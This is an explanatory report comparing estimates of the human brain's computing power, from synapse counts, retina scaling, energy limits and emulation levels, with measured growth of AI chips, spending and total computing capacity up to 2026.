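The last row of the table comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who studied a large type of neuron in the cortex. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of the cell and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. Simpler networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, explaining 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so 10^11 such neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

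Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. Without them, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that inputs can interact in the dendrites in ways that simple addition does not capture.

The result is the best evidence for a very high estimate, but there are several reasons to doubt the figure of 10^21. The network imitates a model of a neuron under random inputs, and nobody can record all the inputs a neuron receives in a living brain. Beniaguev and colleagues also expect that a smaller network could work as well. The most important reason is that predicting what something does can take far more computation than the thing itself can perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do the work of a supercomputer even though predicting it may take one. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a direct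 test, trying to teach a real neuron of this type to recognise handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn to do this.

Dario Amodei, another adviser, gave a reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through one non-linear step that takes 10 FLOP. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If its dendrites instead have ten branches, each of which adds 100 inputs and applies its own non-linear step before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more of these steps than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

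This argument assumes that the model already uses a FLOP for every input at every time-step. With 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike per second, only about one spike arrives per millisecond. A model that adds inputs only when spikes arrive therefore does very little addition, and a hundred extra non-linear steps could increase its computation a hundredfold. But even the higher estimate is well below 10^21 FLOP/s. One FLOP per synapse per millisecond comes to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, and 11 times that is about 10^18 to 10^19.

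### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started instead from a piece of nervous tissue whose job is fairly well understood. The retina, at the back of the eye, sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports differences in light across a small patch of the image, or changes over time, which amounts to detecting edges and motion. Moravec's calculation has four steps:

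1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion.
2. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's estimate is 10^14 instructions per second, or roughly 10^14 FLOP/s if an instruction counts as one FLOP. This is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepts that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, but his figure is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons at a time.

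The scaling factor is a weak point. Moravec uses the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, but other measurements give the retina a much larger volume, which lowers the ratio to about 4,000. His own counts of neurons, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of 1,000. Synapse counts raise the ratio to between 100,000 and a million. These ratios put the estimate for the brain between 10^12 and 10^15.

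Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash didn't come, and adjust to huge changes in brightness. Researchers have therefore built newer models to predict the spikes that leave the eye. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the 0.8 that the cells' variability allows. Carlsmith calculates that a version covering 2,500 cells would need 22.4 billion FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. A million cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. A network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate retinas gives an estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s. With the same scaling ratios, the whole brain would need 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

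Carlsmith gives these figures little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and image-recognition programs give a reason to doubt it. EfficientNet-B2, for example, can name the main object in ten photographs a second using about 10^10 FLOP/s. That is less than half of what the salamander network would use on a small black-and-white image, even though recognizing an object presumably involves some of the same processing as the retina does.

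EfficientNet-B2 can itself serve as a starting point, since it does part of what the brain's visual cortex does. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, and people can recognise roughly ten images per second. Two more numbers are necessary to get from there to a whole brain:

- **The gap in quality.** People recognise many more categories and cope better with unfamiliar images. Carlsmith's middle guess is that matching them would take 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s.
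- **The share of the brain.** His middle guess is that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's.

Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other plausible guesses give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up" and compares estimating the second to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

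Language models make it possible to repeat the calculation for a broader ability, writing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the example in the first section, needs about 10^12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens per second, which is faster than people talk. If writing used 1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain would perform about 10^14 FLOP/s. If it used 10%, the total would be about 10^13 FLOP/s. This estimate uses a far more capable model than Carlsmith had in 2020, but the share of the brain used for writing is still a guess.

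### Working back from energy

Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which is derived in a later section. At body temperature this limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could support at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and produces one, so it loses information. If each FLOP erased one bit, 20 watts would allow at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But an 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, which lowers the maximum to 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase the results of intermediate steps. An efficient digital circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, and at that rate the maximum is about 10^19 FLOP/s.

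The figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from Beniaguev and colleagues is thus more than any conventional computer could perform at 8-bit precision on the brain's power supply, even with perfect components. Either the network does much more arithmetic than the task requires, or neurons work by a very different and more energy-efficient process.

Because of that second possibility, the energy limit is not a strict upper bound on the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain. It limits only how many ordinary FLOP/s a 20-watt machine can do. In Carlsmith's version of the bridge analogy, you can work out the number of bricks in the old bridge from the amount of mortar only if the bridge is made of bricks. In theory, a machine can do any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. For example, a multiplication can usually be run backwards if the machine also keeps one of the inputs. A brain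 that worked this way could do things on 20 watts that would take an ordinary computer far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith thought it very unlikely, because the known parts of the brain waste so much energy. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times as much energy as the Landauer limit. At 20 watts, the brain uses the equivalent of about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second of ATP, its main fuel. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do anything as useful as one FLOP, which would put the ceiling at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, thought that some nearly reversible processes in the brain were possible. Any ceiling on the brain's computation therefore depends on judgements about biology as well as physics.

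### Comparing communication

Much of what computers and brains do is move information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how the brain would score on a standard supercomputer test that measures how fast a machine can search a large random network. The test measures speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), where an edge is a link between two points. If neurons are the points and synapses the links, each synaptic event is one traversal, and the brain performs about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS.

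AI Impacts then found that eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, its capacity would be between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This method is not fully independent of the first, because it uses the same count of synaptic events and multiplies it by about 550 instead of 1 to 100. The 550 reflects how engineers balanced a particular group of machines, and that balance has changed over the years. There is no obvious reason why the brain would have evolved the same balance.

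Christiano's rough comparison with Nvidia's V100 chip gives a lower number. He estimates that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the brain is no better than the V100 at communication, perhaps it is no better at computation either, which would mean 10^14 FLOP/s or less. But matching the brain's memory would probably take thousands of V100s. Carlsmith didn't check either estimate in detail and puts little weight on them.

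### Carlsmith's conclusion and what could change it

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10%. These are his personal degrees of confidence, and he relies most on the count of synaptic events. (His colleague Ajeya Cotra later used the figures to forecast when people could afford to train such systems.)

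The estimate is low mainly because it assumes that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Some neurons may need even shorter time-steps. In owls, the cells that locate sounds respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Learning could also raise the estimate if it depends on complicated chemistry inside each synapse.

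A comparison with a computer chip suggests instead that estimates based on counting synapses could be too high. The V100 chip does about 10^14 FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. The error arises because it takes many transistors to do one useful operation, and the same could be true of synapses. Some evidence for this is that about ten variables can describe most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Evolution also had to work with slow and noisy parts, so an engineer might be able to do the same tasks with less computation.

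Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers more convincing. That seems right for his question, since a single efficient design would show that a given amount of computing is enough. But his experts were not a representative sample, and he suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect low requirements. The chip example also shows how easy it is to count the wrong parts in a machine nobody understands, which could make an estimate too low or too high. So 10^15 is a reasonable central figure, but an error of a hundredfold in either direction would not be surprising.

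### Copying a brain instead of matching it

All these estimates are for a machine that can do what people do, by whatever means. Copying the brain's inner workings could take far more. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, in which they estimated the cost of copying a brain at different levels of detail. These are some of the levels that Carlsmith cites:

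| What the model reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Chemistry of the cell's metabolism | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The estimates are rough. Carlsmith points out that the 10^18 figure doesn't fit the method used for the other rows, which would give 10^19 (10^15 parts, 10 FLOP for each and 1,000 time-steps per second). At the other extreme, a conventional computer doing 10^43 FLOP/s would draw at least 3 × 10^22 watts even at the Landauer limit, more than a billion times the power humanity uses. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, which was not a neutral sample, most participants thought the necessary level of detail was between spikes and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

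*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could learn to write like that person, but if you asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. The report calls this a simulation because it matches only the brain's outputs. An emulation would also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for a less demanding goal than either, a machine with human abilities that needn't resemble any particular person.

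FLOP/s may not be the main obstacle to copying a brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, though with highly simplified neurons. The hardware problems at that scale are now memory and the links between chips. Another obstacle is the cost of finding out what to copy. Mapping the wiring of a zebrafish larva's brain costs roughly $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first complete wiring map, which was of a tiny worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

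Zanichelli and colleagues also describe new measurements that give modellers much more data. Researchers can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, and they have mapped several complete adult fruit fly brains. Carlsmith had noted that nobody could simulate the behaviour of *C. elegans*, the worm from the first wiring map, across a wide range of conditions, even though it has only 302 neurons. Models of the worm now reproduce some specific behaviours.

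But no method can yet record every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers also still don't know which biological details a faithful copy needs, and this uncertainty accounts for most of the spread in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. A similar uncertainty, about which details matter for performance, accounts for much of the spread in Carlsmith's estimates. The new measurements have therefore not yet narrowed the range of FLOP/s estimates.

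### What the spread means for dates

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand can still be useful for forecasting while hardware grows exponentially. As the first section explained, each factor of ten adds only about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years if computing power doubles every two years.

In 2020, Carlsmith put the V100's speed at about 10^14 FLOP/s and its price at about $10,000. Purely for illustration, we can assume that the computing power $10,000 buys has doubled every two years since then and will keep doing so.

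| Assumed brain-equivalent (FLOP/s) | Where the figure comes from | Doublings after 2020 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec's retina estimate | 0 | 2020 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 3.3 | 2027 |
| 10^17 | Top of the range from synaptic events | 10 | 2040 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith's "under 10%" threshold | 23 | 2067 |
| 10^25 | Emulation down to the metabolism | 37 | 2093 |

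The estimates in the first three rows differ by a factor of a thousand, but their dates all fall within 20 years of each other. The dates for Moravec's four-step calculation and Carlsmith's much longer study are less than seven years apart.

With a larger budget, all the dates are earlier. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost roughly $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, so hardware at that budget had exceeded the estimates in the first three rows by then.

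The last two rows need 23 and 37 doublings, so they depend much more on how long the growth continues.

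## Measured growth of computing hardware up to 2026

How soon computers match a given estimate of the brain's computing power depends on how fast hardware improves. The oldest records of that improvement cover the number of parts on a chip and the cost and energy use of a calculation. Records for AI chips cover far fewer years but are more detailed, because analysts can estimate how many of each type customers bought.

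### Components, cost and energy

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published a short magazine article on integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. He asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. With too few, the package makes up most of the cost, and with too many, defects ruin too large a share of the chips. Moore saw from a handful of data points going back to 1959 that the best number had roughly doubled every year, reaching about 60 by 1965. He projected that it would keep doubling for ten more years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

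In 1975 Moore attributed the growth so far to larger chips, finer features and cleverer use of space. He thought designers could save little more space through cleverness, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by about 1980. This later forecast is what people now usually mean by Moore's law, and it has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor (1971) had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 (2022) has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, or one every two years. About six of those doublings came from enlarging the chip from 12 to 814 square millimetres.

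Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not their speed. The popular version, a doubling every 18 months, comes from David House, an Intel executive who was forecasting performance and took into account that transistors were also getting faster. Clock speeds stopped rising much in the mid-2000s because chips were getting too hot, and since then performance gains have come mainly from doing more operations at once.

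The economist William Nordhaus measured the cost of computing instead. His 2007 paper covers two centuries of computing, from sums done by hand through mechanical calculators and punched-card machines to electronic computers. He compared their speed at standard arithmetic and, for later machines, their scores on benchmark programs, then accounted for the cost of owning and operating them. He found that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. That is 41 to 46 doublings, most of which came after a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War.

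Epoch AI has also charted the cost of computing alongside that of other technologies. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that on this chart the cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions in the 60 years from 1940. That is 37 to 40 halvings, or one about every 1.5 to 1.6 years.

In 2011, Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues measured the growth of computers' energy efficiency. They took estimates of computer speed, many of them from Nordhaus, and divided them by the power each machine drew at full load. They found that operations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years since 1946, a trend now called Koomey's law. A later analysis by Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found a doubling time of about 1.5 years up to 2000 and about 2.7 years after that. Ten years of growth multiplies efficiency by about 100 at the earlier rate and by about 13 at the later one.

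Koomey's law fit the data closely for half a century, but the fit did not explain the growth in efficiency or indicate that it would slow. The growth had depended on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrank, and it slowed when chipmakers could no longer do that as easily. Chipmakers also used Moore's law for decades as a target when planning new products, so that trend was partly a result of their efforts to keep it going.

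### The speed of AI chips

Most AI computing runs on graphics processors (GPUs), first developed for video games, or on chips designed for AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) fits trend lines to the specifications of 47 chips that researchers used for notable AI work between 2010 and 2023. Peak speed at 32-bit precision doubled every 2.3 years, the same rate as for a much larger set of ordinary GPUs. Memory size and the speed of moving data to and from memory doubled only about every four years.

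Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, followed Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found faster growth. The rate depended on the precision:

| Precision | Doubling time of peak speed (years) | Growth in ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.05 to 3.79 | 6 to 29 times |
| 32-bit | 1.67 | 63 times |
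| 16-bit | 1.43 | 127 times |

The choice of chips affects the estimated doubling time at least as much. An Epoch AI analysis from October 2024, which Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, found a doubling time of 2.3 years, compared with 1.43 years for Nvidia's data-centre chips, though both figures use 16-bit speeds. Over a decade, doubling every 2.3 years gives about 20-fold growth, while doubling every 1.43 years gives about 127-fold.

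Chipmakers have focused more on low-precision arithmetic because AI models work well with it. In the 2023 dataset, chips were on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32, and about 13 times as fast at 8 bits. If halving the precision only doubled the speed, as in the first section's rule of thumb, these figures would be 2 and 4. The extra speed comes mainly from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

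Going from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gave about 3.7 doublings, as much as 32-bit speed gained in 8.5 years. This is a real improvement for a program that works equally well at 8 bits, but a chart that joins an old chip's 32-bit speed to a new chip's 8-bit speed makes a one-time change look like part of a steady trend. Lowering precision further can't add much more, because a 4-bit format can be halved only twice.

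### Performance per dollar

The 2023 dataset gives a doubling time of 2.1 years for price-performance, or growth of about 39% a year. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that price-performance grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, for the chips customers bought between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. The 90% ranges overlap (1.6 to 2.9 years for the older estimate and 1.4 to 2.3 for the newer one), so the difference could be due to chance, but the methods also differ in several ways.

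| | 2023 dataset | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010 to 2023 | 2023 to 2025 |
| One data point | One model of chip, however many were sold | All chips sold in a quarter, weighted by spending |
| Performance | Peak 32-bit operations per second | Peak operations per second times bits per number |
| Price | Release price, or cloud rental price minus an assumed profit | Estimated price paid by the chip's main owner |

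Multiplying by the number of bits prevents lower precision from inflating the result. A trillion 8-bit operations count the same as half a trillion 16-bit ones. This measure still includes the gains from tensor cores, which the 32-bit figures leave out.

Because the average is weighted by spending, a chip with high performance per dollar barely affects it if few people buy the chip. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but less than 3% of spending went to it. The average also includes the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules, which offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

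Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. From 2023 to mid-2024 it grew only 6% a year, because most buyers were moving from Nvidia's A100 to the H100, which was much faster but so much more expensive that in 2023 it gave only about 27% more performance per dollar. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over most of the spending, and performance per dollar grew by close to 100% a year. The 49% figure is an average of the slow and fast periods, and few quarters were close to it. A longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is about 200 times as fast. It therefore gives 37 times the performance per dollar, which is a doubling about every 1.7 years.

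Prices depend on profits as well as technology. Epoch AI uses the market price for Nvidia's chips, which includes a large profit for Nvidia, but for Google's and Amazon's own chips it uses what the companies pay to have them made. This difference accounts for part of the TPU's lead. Price-performance can also improve without better technology. The estimated price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which by itself gave buyers 15% more computing per dollar. Stronger competition could lower prices further, but only until the sellers' profit is gone.

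### Energy efficiency

The AI chips in the 2023 dataset doubled their energy efficiency every 3.0 years at 32-bit precision, close to Koomey's rate for computers since 2000. Nvidia's data-centre chips improved faster, doubling their efficiency about every 1.9 years at 32 bits and 1.6 years at 16 bits. These estimates combine the growth in the chips' speed with Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that the chips' power consumption doubled only about every 15 years.

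According to the specifications in Epoch AI's chip data, an H100 does about 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an A100, the generation before it, and draws up to 700 watts instead of 400. Operations per joule therefore rose by a factor of 1.8. Operations per dollar rose by much less, as the previous comparison showed.

Figures for whole installations fall in between. Heffernan cites an improvement of about 34% a year in computing per watt for large AI clusters, which is a doubling every 2.4 years. OpenAI's growth is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that the company tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year, so its computing per watt rose by about a third each year.

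Figures for single chips leave out much of the electricity that a data centre uses. According to Epoch AI, an AI data centre typically draws about twice the maximum rated power of its AI chips, because the rest of the servers, the network and the building use power too. If that overhead stays at the same proportion, it lowers efficiency but doesn't change how fast efficiency improves.

### How much AI computing there is

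Total computing capacity has grown much faster than individual chips have improved. The latest estimate, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026, is that the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is down from about sixfold a year in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI finds some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

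Growth in the computing stock, which also includes chips sold in earlier years, has slowed as well. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It tripled in 2025, and grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's chips but starts in 2019, gives 2.3 times a year. These rates could all be correct for their own periods, so someone who wants a high or low rate to extrapolate can get one by choosing the start date.

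If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total stock of computing capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Chips sold in the latest twelve months would then make up 60% of all capacity, and those from the latest two years 84%. The total therefore depends little on how long old chips last, which is disputed.

These totals are estimates, because the companies don't regularly publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and the estimated price of each chip. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. The estimates for Amazon are the least certain. Most of the 90% ranges for individual chips extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central figure. As with the brain estimates, an error of that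 size in the total would shift dates only a little, here by about five months.

### Better chips or more money

The capacity sold in a period equals the money spent multiplied by the performance per dollar:

capacity sold = spending × performance per dollar.

Capacity doubles when either factor doubles, so the doublings of the two factors add up to the total number of doublings. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives the following split, with spending in 2025 dollars.

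| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips (billions) | $39 | $120 | $196 |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Growth in capacity sold | | 3.8 times | 3.1 times |

From 2023 to 2025, spending rose fivefold and performance per dollar rose 2.35 times, so the computing capacity sold rose almost twelvefold. That is about three and a half doublings, 2.3 from higher spending and 1.2 from better or cheaper chips. Spending therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the growth.

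Spending produced about 85% of the growth in 2024, when performance per dollar was nearly flat for the first half of the year, but only 43% in 2025, when Blackwell arrived. Spending's share also depends on the period measured. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, spending rose from $3.8 billion to $60.1 billion and accounted for three-quarters of the growth. The 2024 figure is somewhat too high because data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in that year. Their chips made up roughly a tenth of spending in early 2024, so this doesn't change the overall pattern.

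Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity installed in 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, was 2.7 times that installed in 2024, slightly below the 3.1 times in the table. Epoch AI's estimate uses 8-bit speeds and counts installed chips instead of sold ones.

If performance per dollar continues to grow 49% a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or 68% a year, for new capacity to keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Starting from $196 billion in 2025, spending would reach about $2.6 trillion in 2030. By about 2037 it would exceed the world economy's present annual output of roughly $115 trillion. Growth in spending must therefore slow well before then, even if performance per dollar keeps improving at the same rate.

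If spending stopped growing, new capacity would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. Over ten years it would grow about 54-fold, compared with about 9,500-fold at the current rate. The stock would also grow more slowly.

The two factors in this split affect each other. Rising sales pay for the design of new chips and the factories that make them, so chips might also improve more slowly if spending levelled off. Better chips, in turn, give customers a reason to spend more. The calculation therefore can't show how much chips would have improved with a smaller market.

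Leading developers' spending on computing still appears to be rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from 18 November 2026 that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Much of that money is spent on renting computers, so it is not directly comparable with the purchases in the table.

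### The largest machines and training runs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems built from 2019 to 2025, reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI adds that their hardware cost and power needs both doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore improved only about 25% a year, and about three-quarters of the performance growth came from higher spending. According to Heffernan, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose by about 1.6 times a year, but the faster chips also cost more.

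More recently, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown even faster. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, Colossus 1, built by the company now called SpaceXAI, had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. By late May 2026 the record was about 760,000, at Meta's Prometheus site. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a million that July, and in November its *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest. The biggest site then planned, Meta's Hyperion, was due to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. The published plans therefore imply that the record will double about every eight months from its May 2026 level, only slightly slower than the recent rate.

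The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to an estimate from September 2026. Comparing the doubling times for power and computing shows that about 70% of the growth in the largest sites came from supplying more power and 30% from getting more computing out of each watt. Energy efficiency at these sites would then have doubled about every two years. A record site can also grow faster than the world's computing stock if its owner concentrates more chips in one place, but only for a while, because the site can't hold more chips than exist.

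Training compute for the leading language models has grown faster still, by a factor of about five each year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it doubles roughly every five months. The largest run in Epoch AI's estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so larger runs have probably taken place since then.

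The total computation in a training run depends on the length of the run, the number of chips and their speed. According to Epoch AI figures reported by Heffernan, for leading models trained since 2018, the number of chips grew about 1.7 times a year, the length of the run 1.5 times and the speed of the chips 1.4 times. Together these give growth of only 3.6 times a year, which doesn't fully account for the fivefold annual growth since 2020. Faster chips contributed only about a quarter of the growth.

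Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate for many more years. If a run of 100 days became 1.5 times as long every year, after five years it would take 760 days, and newer chips and methods would make it obsolete before it finished. Without longer runs, training compute would grow 3.3 times a year instead of five, which is about how fast the computing stock grew from 2022 to the end of 2025. If training compute kept growing five times a year while the stock grew 2.5 times a year, the largest runs would take up a rapidly increasing share of all AI computing.

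### Peak speed and useful work

Almost all these figures use peak speed, which real programs don't reach. Epoch AI gives typical rates of 20 to 70% of peak for training AI models and 5 to 20% for common supercomputer work. Peak speed would grow at the same rate as actual speed if this percentage stayed the same, but the percentage differs between chips and tasks.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of chips' capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result therefore depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed.

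By this measure, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6 times. Most of the difference comes from Blackwell chips, which made up half of the peak capacity but about 73% of the capacity for agents. A GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but its lead in peak arithmetic is much smaller.

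Peak speed therefore understated a year's progress at this task. However, the index only estimates what hardware could do, and it leaves out how well the software uses each chip. When Epoch AI tested the index with a model called Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

The unusually fast growth probably won't last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. In Epoch AI's model, the next step, from the GB300 to a chip in Nvidia's Rubin generation, is only a 2.2-fold improvement, compared with eightfold from the H200 to the GB300.

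The price of an AI answer has fallen faster than any of these hardware measures has improved. Tom's Hardware reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of answering a question with a model that scores at least 81.25% on a test of graduate-level science falls about 13-fold a year. If hardware contributed the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, the remaining factor of almost nine came from other sources, such as smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

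## Present machines and the brain compared on operations, memory, energy and speed

A single Nvidia H100 chip does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, twice the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimated, mainly by counting synaptic events, would match the brain. But its memory holds less than 1/700 of the lowest estimate of what the brain's synapses could store, and it draws up to 35 times as much power as the brain. Whether machines are ahead therefore depends on the measure, and some measures depend on an assumption about the brain that nobody can yet check.

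### The computing stock counted in brains

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The H100's peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the computing stock was

20 million × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

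Sales up to the middle of 2025 came to about 12 million H100-equivalents, and total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times over the following year, as Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. That gives a newer total of about 31 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table divides both totals by four possible brain-equivalents. Its last column shows how many times the 2026 stock would have to double to equal all eight billion living human brains.

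| Assumed brain-equivalent (FLOP/s) | Brains, end of 2025 | Brains, mid-2026 | Doublings to eight billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 billion | 6 billion | 0.4 |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 60 million | 7 |
| 10^17 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 14 |
| 10^21 | 40 | 60 | 27 |

At 10^15 FLOP/s each, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is about 130 times the 2026 stock, or about seven doublings. Estimating when the stock would reach that total requires assuming a growth rate that lasts for all seven doublings. Even then, the chips would need programs that use each 10^15 FLOP/s as well as a brain does.

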